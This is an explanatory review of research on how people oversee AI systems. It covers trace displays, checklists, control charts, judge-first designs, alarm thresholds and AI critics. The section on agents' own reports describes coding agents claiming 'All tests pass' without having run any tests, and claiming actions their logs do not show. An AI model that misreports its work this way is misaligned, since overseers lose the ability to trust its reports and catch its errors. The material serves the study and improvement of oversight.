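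Participants' reasons are more informative than the ranking. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the plan, which can be sound even when the agent has failed to carry out one of the steps. However, participants also felt lost when they could not see the process. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited evidence. Several particularly liked the list of assumptions, and one valued the checklist for showing what the agent had failed to find.

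### Finding errors faster without finding more

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a checklist to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants, again from a large technology company, each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with the plain trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

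The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Plain trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
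| Time when people caught the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed the error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants seem to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new interface than with the plain trace. The new interface therefore seems to have helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but not to find more of them.

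The rise in confidence is a worse sign, because an overseer who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look again. The green ticks may have contributed by making the agent's claims more convincing. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one. One participant accepted an answer because the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

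With only 12 people, these figures are very uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for time includes no effect. The interval for the confidence result barely excludes zero, and that result is based on about 11 missed errors per interface and is one of several comparisons. A study would need roughly 240 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18, assuming a moderate correlation between each person's scores with the two interfaces. Some participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

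A small study can reveal how a layout misleads people, because even one participant who explains why they trusted a wrong answer has identified a real hazard. But a small study can't establish how common the hazard is or which layout is best. A designer could reasonably borrow this work's idea of listing assumptions, but should test any green ticks on more people before relying on them.

### Looking things up is easier to improve than noticing errors

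Other new trace displays have produced larger gains, but mostly on tests of whether people can find information. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. Each desk has a timeline, a feed that separates kinds of action, and previews of the agent's files. Eight participants each answered questions about two research runs by an AI agent, one shown in AgentGUI and the other in a standard dashboard.

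Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38 percent less time with AgentGUI. Accuracy was 93 percent with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard, although one person's score of 50 percent lowered the dashboard average. The quiz asked about things such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced, and it told people where to look. An overseer facing a silent error doesn't have a specific question to answer or instructions on where to look.

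*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing error detection. It evaluated VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with the diagram and five with an ordinary text log. They answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the diagram, taking 44 seconds per question, compared with 76 percent and 100 seconds with the log.

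Some of these questions asked people to locate an error or identify its cause, while others asked what the agent had done, and the averages combine all of them. People who are asked where an error is also learn that there is one. VibeTrace marks failed actions in red, which is a strong cue when software has reported a failure. In one case, a user clicked on three red steps and found that the first failure was harmless and the other two happened because the agent lacked the tool for saving files. But VibeTrace would not mark a guessed ticket price in red, because a guess is not a failed action.

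These displays may be most useful once an overseer suspects a problem. In the checklist study, by contrast, participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, and they still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. VibeTrace also lets the user return to an earlier step and start a new branch with fresh instructions, keeping the work done up to that point.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

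Coding agents usually finish by writing the user a message about what they did. Yan and colleagues interviewed twelve experienced users, who questioned the reliability of these summaries and preferred displays based on actions they could observe. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final reports with logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The logs are more independent evidence than the reports because the software running the agent records each action as it happens.

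The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a language model to work out from each report which types of action the agent had taken. The model's reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

A short report has to leave out most actions, but the reader can't tell from it whether the missing ones matter. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report gave little warning of such changes.

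Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One included "All tests pass", although the agent had only read files and searched through the tests, not run them. Another agent reported sending its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common unsupported claims were, because the language model they used to judge the claims agreed poorly with a human reader. When the two disagreed, the model usually gave the agent too much credit.

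They also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types, such as reading, editing and running commands. For each report R, they calculated how much of its sequence appeared in the same order in the plan P and in the log L, then took the difference:

Repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

C is the share of the report's steps that match the plan or log it is compared with. In an invented example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests, then reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests. All three reported steps match the plan but only two match the log, so the repair score is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33. A positive score means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

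The median score was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, but scores rose as the work departed further from the plan. This result is only suggestive, because the measure itself produces part of the pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so the score can't be positive. The unsupported claims are a more direct reason for caution, because an overseer who reads "All tests pass" may skip the tests.

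Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome an agent claims to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. A claim about tests would link to the test run and its results. This would give the overseer a cue that does not depend on the agent's wording, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not build or test the proposal.

### How developers read traces at work

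A trace helps only if people read it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents work, and most never set out to read the agents' reasoning, though they skimmed when they did look. They noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for too many turns.

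They did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and they used several shortcuts. Some trusted the work if the plan looked sensible, and one said they didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the result. This is risky, because the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions abandoned an average of 28 percent of their planned steps. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects in code that passed its checks.

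Developers trusted the agent most in areas they knew little about, such as when it used an unfamiliar programming library. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, even though different models often make the same mistakes. Each new attempt by the agent also gave developers more to read, because a request to fix one thing could lead to changes elsewhere.

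One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues depended on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. It is sensible to check more closely when errors are likely to do more harm, but a tool that shows the same amount of detail for both kinds of work makes this harder.

Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, quick to finish and fairly easy to review. Longer tasks may require more monitoring while the agent works. The interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut let through, but they do suggest that designers should expect people to skim the trace and should put guessed values, missing information and untested claims at the top. Software can search the rest for known problems so that the overseer doesn't have to.

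### Split screens divide attention

Watching an agent live creates a different problem, because the overseer may have to follow what it writes and what it does at the same time. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator. They built websites with deceptive features, such as consent boxes that were already ticked. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks on these sites themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. A split screen showed the agent's written plan next to the web page.

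Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen had to infer why the agent had made its choices. One assumed that the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. This guessing took participants' attention away from the page. Several also never considered alternatives to the item the agent had selected.

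Oversight still helped overall. Participants avoided the deception more often when watching the agent than when working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They often avoided it by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, without recognising the trick. They also nearly always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation. Because they were watching recordings, they could pause or skip ahead but not take over, so the study does not show how well they would have corrected a live agent.

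Tang and colleagues propose putting the agent's reasons on the web page, as short notes or highlights next to the relevant items. The overseer would then have one place to look. Nobody in the study used such a display, and notes beside the agent's choice could draw even more attention away from the alternatives. Designers should therefore test whether people still notice items the agent did not select.

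### Tracking many outputs on a control chart

A trace covers one run, so it can't show whether a system is getting worse. The safety officer who monitors the radiology tool needs a dashboard to see that. The simplest useful figure is the override rate, the share of the tool's results that radiologists reject. This rate varies from day to day by chance. A control chart, which factories have used for about a century, helps the officer distinguish that variation from a real change.

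All the numbers in the following example are invented. Radiologists at a group of hospitals review 500 of the tool's results a day and usually override 4 percent, or 20 of them. The standard error of the daily rate is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

The chart has a line at 4 percent and limits three standard errors above and below it (three-sigma limits), at about 6.6 and 1.4 percent. The officer investigates any day with 34 or more overrides, or with six or fewer. Even if nothing has changed, the rate will fall outside the limits by chance about once a year.

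The daily limits are wide enough to hide a gradual decline. If the true override rate rose to 5 percent, the observed rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of crossing the upper limit each day, so the officer would wait about three weeks on average for a signal. Pooling seven days of results narrows the limits to about 3 and 5 percent. After the same rise, the weekly rate would cross the upper limit about every other week. But a weekly chart is slow to reveal a sudden failure, such as a faulty software update, so the officer needs both daily and weekly charts.

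A rate outside the limits doesn't reveal its own cause. A rise may mean that the model has drifted, or that a new policy has made radiologists readier to object. A fall may mean that the model has improved, or that they have stopped checking. The override rate depends on the tool's error rate e, the share of errors that radiologists flag (H) and the share of sound results that they flag (F):

Override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F

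| What has happened | e | H | F | Override rate | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual state | 5% | 60% | 1% | 4.0% | 10 |
| The model has drifted | 12% | 60% | 1% | 8.1% | 24 |
| The model has improved | 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 1.3% | 1 |
| Radiologists check less | 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 20 |
| The model has drifted and radiologists check less | 12% | 30% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 42 |

The chart looks almost the same whether the model has improved or the radiologists have stopped checking, although they miss one error a day in the first case and 20 in the second. In the last row, radiologists miss four times as many errors as usual, but the chart shows no change because the override rate stays at 4 percent.

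The officer therefore needs a measure of errors that does not depend on the original radiologist's decision. A second radiologist could re-read 20 randomly chosen accepted scans a day without seeing the tool's result. If the second radiologist caught every error, ten days of re-reading would uncover about four missed errors in the usual state and 17 or 18 in the situation in the last row. This would take a skilled person's time, but no improvement to the chart could replace it. Data on how long radiologists keep each scan open are easier to collect and might show that they have stopped looking, though a radiologist can leave a scan open without examining it.

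The officer also has to choose the starting point carefully. If radiologists were already accepting results without checking when the hospital set the 4 percent line, poor oversight would look normal on the chart. A few weeks of re-reading before setting the line would show how many errors go undetected at that rate.

A single chart for all 500 scans can hide a problem with one machine. Suppose a new scanner produces 50 of them, and the override rate for those scans rises from 4 to 12 percent. The overall rate rises only to 4.8 percent, which is inside both the daily and the weekly limits. On a weekly chart for that scanner alone, the upper limit would be about 7 percent, so the problem would stand out. Separate charts for 20 scanners or patient groups would produce a few false alarms a year, which is acceptable if someone has time to investigate them.

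## Choosing when the overseer sees the AI's answer

The second radiologist who re-reads scans for the safety officer does not see the tool's result. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already seen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

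### Four sequences

Most tools show the AI's answer before the overseer has judged the case. For example, a radiologist opens a scan with the tool's estimate of 3 percent already on the screen and decides whether to accept it.

In a judgement-first sequence, the overseer reads a scan and records "bleed" or "no bleed". The software then shows the AI tool's score, and the overseer can change her answer.

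With hypothesis-driven support, the tool shows her the evidence for and against a bleed, and for and against alternatives such as harmless calcium. She weighs the evidence herself, and the tool never gives a verdict. But if the tool has missed the bright patch, its evidence may leave the patch out too.

With independent aggregation, the radiologist and the tool each record an answer without seeing the other's. If the answers match, the hospital accepts them. If they differ, a second radiologist, who also doesn't see the tool's answer, reads the scan and decides.

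The last three sequences all give her a reason to study the images of the patient with the fresh bleed, whereas a reassuring score does not. The sequences differ in how much work they require and in what happens when she and the tool disagree.

### Making people think before they see advice

Cognitive forcing makes a person commit to an answer, wait or ask before seeing advice. This is meant to make them think about the case itself instead of relying on a general impression that the AI is usually right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated AI got 75 percent of the meals right. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

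| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing helped people resist bad advice, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. A rough calculation from the averages suggests this is because it made participants less accurate when the AI was right, from about 72 percent with immediate advice to 67 percent with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct predictions. On the same rough figures, forcing seems to have made participants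 a little better at recognising the AI's errors (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and readier to object (c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2).

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not more difficult to work with. They also liked them slightly less on average (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), though this difference could be due to chance. The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

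The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to choose the 30-second wait over a simple button. The wait would add an hour a day for someone who reviews 120 outputs daily.

Newer tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

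*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to answer "what if" questions about changing a step, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the "what if" group accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so neither exercise clearly beat having no exercise. The assumptions group also gave the most accurate feedback in the raw comparison, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, it had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without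 exercises. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group did worse at rejecting flawed work.

### When specialists judge first

Specialists have their own knowledge to draw on, so committing to an answer first might help them more. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed an answer when the AI disagreed, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion about the disagreement. Answering first seems to have made them anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. But it took no extra time, because they had to read the X-rays anyway.

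Delayed advice worked better in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), where physicians who received advice after making their own diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it with the patient's information. Physicians who received no advice were the least accurate. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers attribute this partly to closer engagement with the AI's reasoning. The veterinary radiologists saw only a confidence score and a flag for each finding, which may have given them little reason to change their minds.

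The difficulty of the case may also matter. In an experiment in *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Judging before seeing the AI's answer helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on difficult ones. According to the researchers, the physicians resisted the AI when it contradicted them because the contradiction threatened their sense of themselves as experts.

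Another option is to show the AI's answer only when it differs from the person's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people comparing faces. Participants kept their correct answer 84 percent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but kept their wrong answer only 41 percent of the time when it rightly did. They were therefore fairly good at judging whether the AI's differing answer was correct, although their overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of people who always saw the advice. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, participants had made the same mistake, so the interface gave them no reason to reconsider.

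### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still centers on the AI's recommendation. The person has to think harder, but the tool explains only the option it recommends and offers no help with the others. Miller proposes hypothesis-driven support instead.

Benk and Miller compared the two approaches with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words, some of them misleading, contained a particular theme. GPT-4 produced the AI material, which was right 70 percent of the time. One group had no AI, three groups saw a recommendation (alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations), and one group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

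Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion (c) did. Here, c measures how much evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present, not before objecting to the AI. Compared with having no AI, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and exploration tools. With AI but no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because people make different errors while their accuracy stays the same. Knowing more about the task improved people's d′ but did not prevent the shift.

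People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion (c) of about 1.16, and recommendations moved them towards neutral. Whether that shift is an improvement depends on which error does more harm. It is more worrying that people who saw recommendations, alone or with explanations, lowered their criterion further between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles. The tool may gradually change the standard of evidence that an organisation sets for its staff.

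People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with hypothesis-driven support, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone, and were no more accurate. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so specialists might benefit more from the evidence.

Tools can also warn of a risk without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 experiment, people decided whether to call the police to an emergency. They followed a biased AI when it recommended calling the police, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence. Clinicians still responded to flags from an unbiased model.

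A tool can still steer people without recommending a single option. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared a recommended treatment with lists of options to consider or to avoid. When the AI wrongly listed good treatment plans as ones to avoid, the share of participants' decisions that matched those plans fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. A designer who chooses which hypotheses to display therefore influences the decision, and needs to check what the list leaves out.

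### Combining separate judgements

Independent aggregation avoids asking people to judge the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrests. The researchers took the judgements people had made without AI, paired them in every possible way, and used the second judgement whenever the first disagreed with the AI. They compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice.

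Separate judgements were more accurate than judgements made with the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. In 16 comparisons with people who had seen explanations, separate judgements did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. The main reason is that people usually rejected correct advice that contradicted them. When the AI was right and the person had disagreed, people with advice adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time, while a second person working independently reached that answer 71 percent of the time.

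Separate judgements were more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, but when it was wrong they were about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, people with advice rejected its answer 80 percent of the time, but the second person did so only 47 percent of the time. The second person often sided with the AI because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as it does. Separate judgements may therefore be the worse method where an uncaught AI error does far more harm than a needless override.

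Advice can also be more accurate overall than separate judgements. Separate judgements did worse in three comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. At that level of accuracy, a second person is almost guessing and cannot reliably settle a disagreement. According to the researchers' model, advice is also more accurate if people are good enough at telling when it is right. They need little of this skill when people and the AI are only moderately accurate, but a lot when both are very accurate.

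### A worked example

In this invented example, a person is right 80 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent. Each case has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.80 × 0.85, or 68 percent of cases, and both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percent. They therefore agree on 71 percent of cases. A second person, who is also right 80 percent of the time, settles the other 29 percent:

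Accuracy = 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.80 = 0.912, or 91.2%

Now suppose there is no second person. The first person sees the AI's answer after judging and responds as people in the ten datasets did on average, adopting 34 percent of right answers that contradict their own and rejecting 80 percent of wrong ones. Accuracy is then 0.68 + 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.34, or 83.4 percent, which is slightly worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, people correct 96 of the AI's 150 errors under either arrangement. But the first person, deciding alone, also overrides 112 of the AI's right answers, compared with 34 when a second person decides.

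The gain shrinks if the first person and the AI are both wrong in more cases, such as 10 percent instead of 3, while each remains as accurate as before. The disputed cases may also be harder than average, so the table includes a second person who gets only 60 percent of them right.

| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 750 |
| Both wrong, so nobody looks again | 30 | 100 |
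| Disputed, so a second person decides | 290 | 150 |
| Accuracy if the second person gets 80% of disputes right | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy if the second person gets 60% of disputes right | 85.4% | 84.0% |

In the worst of these situations, the whole procedure is less accurate than the AI alone. The number of disputes also falls by almost half, which a manager could see as an improvement, even though more than three times as many errors go unreviewed.

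At five minutes each, the 290 extra reviews take about 24 hours. If errors are independent, they produce 78 more right answers than giving the first person advice, or about one for every four reviews. In the ten datasets, between 20 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person.

### Matching the sequence to the work

Time pressure is a reason to show the AI's answer at once, since a person with only seconds may not be able to form a judgement first. Where the AI's errors could be serious, a flag that describes the danger may be safer than an instruction. Having people judge first is more practical when they already examine every case in full, as the veterinary radiologists did. It also leaves a record of what each person thought before seeing the AI's answer. The safety officer could use that record to tell whether a falling override rate means the tool has improved or radiologists have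 stopped objecting to it.

Few organisations that handle thousands of AI outputs a day can pay for a full human judgement on each. They could ask overseers to judge a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer, and show the answer immediately on the rest. Which cases need a person at all is a separate decision about the level of automation.

The overseer's own skill at the task matters most for independent aggregation. Berger and colleagues found that the least accurate third of people scored 17 points higher than they did with advice when one of the most accurate people settled their disputes, and about 1 point lower when another of the least accurate did. An employer with only a few experts should therefore have them settle the disputed cases. If no one on staff does much better than chance, judging first adds little, and the organisation needs another way to check the AI.

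For some work, making a full judgement before seeing the AI's answer is impractical. A programmer who has to write the code before seeing the AI's version gains little from having the AI. Before opening the AI's solution, the programmer could instead write down a few results that correct code must produce, such as a total of zero after a full refund. The programmer would still be committing first, with much less work, but someone would need to test whether this exposes more errors.

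## Setting alarms and using AI checkers

Once a programmer has listed the results that correct code must produce, software can test every version against that list and raise an alarm when a result is wrong. One person can then oversee far more code than they could read. Most outputs, such as a summary of a patient's notes, have no such list to test against, so designers may use an AI checker, a second automated system that looks for errors in the first one's output. In both cases, the designer must choose how much evidence of a fault should trigger an alarm and what the overseer sees when it goes off.

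### Choosing a threshold

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and 20 of them are wrong. A checker scores each output for signs of error and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 20 | 18 (90%) | 15 (75%) |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 980 | 98 (10%) | about 20 (2%) |
| Total alarms | 116 | about 35 |
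| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 43% |
| Errors left unflagged | 2 | 5 |
| Time to check the alarms, at five minutes each | 9.7 hours | 2.9 hours |

The loose setting seems accurate, yet more than five in six of its alarms are false. The reason is the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with. There are 49 sound outputs for every wrong one, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If e is the base rate, and H and F are the checker's hit and false alarm rates:

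Share of alarms that are real = e × H / (e × H + (1 − e) × F)

At the loose setting, the share of alarms that are real is 0.018 / 0.116, or 16 percent. For half the alarms to be real at the same hit rate, the checker could flag only about 1.8 percent of sound outputs.

The checker's sensitivity (d′) is about 2.6 at the loose setting and 2.7 at the strict one, so the settings differ mainly in their criterion. Switching from strict to loose catches three more errors and adds about 78 false alarms. If the overseer examines every alarm and recognises every error, the switch is worthwhile when a missed error does more than 26 times as much harm as a needless check.

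The best alarm threshold, like an overseer's best criterion, changes as the AI system improves. If only 2 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the loose setting would still raise about 102 alarms, but fewer than 2 percent of them would flag actual errors.

### How people respond to each setting

People who meet mostly false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, like the programmer who ignored every highlight after seeing too many. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. In the invented example, an overseer who opened half of the 116 alarms at random would find about nine errors. They would have to open at least 83 percent of the alarms to find 15 errors, which they could find in under three hours with the strict setting.

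With the strict setting, people may stop looking at unflagged outputs, just as readers may skip unmarked passages. Skipping any single unflagged output is reasonable, because only one in 193 is wrong. At five minutes per output, an overseer would spend about 16 hours reading for every error found. But if nobody reads the unflagged outputs, all five errors get through, and nobody will notice if the checker gets worse.

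*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates both approaches for food-assistance payments in the United States. When reviewers looked only at cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI flagged every detectable error, and 17 if it flagged 60 percent of them. When reviewers also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the numbers were 27 and 25, so the result depended less on how many errors the AI flagged. The simulation assumes that 80 percent of flags mark real errors, a far higher share than in either setting in the table.

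### Why people miss rare errors

Even an overseer who opens every output may miss errors because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and may also want more evidence before they report a target. Some misses may be slips, because people in a later laboratory experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

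Experts also tend to miss targets that appear rarely. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. According to the summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in normal work and 12 percent of them in the session. Part of the gap could come from the test setting, where a false alarm would not frighten a patient.

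One kind of error can be rare even when errors overall are not. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An overseer who regularly catches wrong dates in AI-written letters may therefore miss the one letter addressed to the wrong patient.

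The effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. In their own experiment with 102 students, people caught more rare targets when the researchers used a form of seeded error, mixing in extra known targets with feedback. Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the extra ones. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they rose in an earlier test of a similar method.

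An alarm also changes how common errors are in the outputs the overseer reads. In the invented example, 2 percent of all outputs are wrong, but at the strict setting, 43 percent of flagged outputs and 0.5 percent of unflagged outputs are wrong. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be weaker for flagged outputs and stronger for unflagged ones, so a quick skim of the unflagged outputs is likely to find few errors.

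### Alarms that state how likely an error is

The designer doesn't have to choose a single threshold. A likelihood alarm has several grades, each corresponding to a different chance that something is wrong. Combining the two settings gives these grades:

| Grade | Outputs | Errors among them | Chance that an output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: passes the strict threshold | about 35 | 15 | 43% |
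| Amber: passes only the loose threshold | about 81 | 3 | 4% |
| No alarm | about 884 | 2 | 0.2% |

An overseer with time for 60 checks could examine every red alarm and some of the amber ones, and find about 16 errors. Without grades, an overseer who checked 60 of the 116 alarms at random would find about nine.

A Google DeepMind experiment supports using the likelihood of error to decide what people should check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) built an AI checker that searches the web and judges whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's AI model, is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Over 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of online workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or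 lower, the checker was right 60.5 percent of the time and people 71.3 percent. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Showing the likelihood to people worked less well. In a later round, one group rated sentences while seeing the checker's verdict and its confidence, worded like "low (65%)". When the verdict was wrong, this group did significantly worse than people who had no help, even though the checker's confidence in those verdicts was never above 62 percent. A group that saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. A designer can therefore use likelihood to order the overseer's queue, but should test how it affects people's ratings before displaying it next to a verdict.

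### Critics that describe the fault

An alarm signals only that something may be wrong, whereas a critique written by a language model can point to a passage and describe the supposed fault. OpenAI built an early model for writing such critiques, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers then ranked AI-written critiques of the code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT.

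CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' experience, who took about 50 minutes per review. It also reported more trivial faults and more bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust the length of its critiques, which worked like an alarm threshold because longer critiques tended to report both more real bugs and more false ones.

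When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, their reviews were more complete than those of unaided contractors and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. Working this way, they filtered out false alarms well but may not find much that the critic missed.

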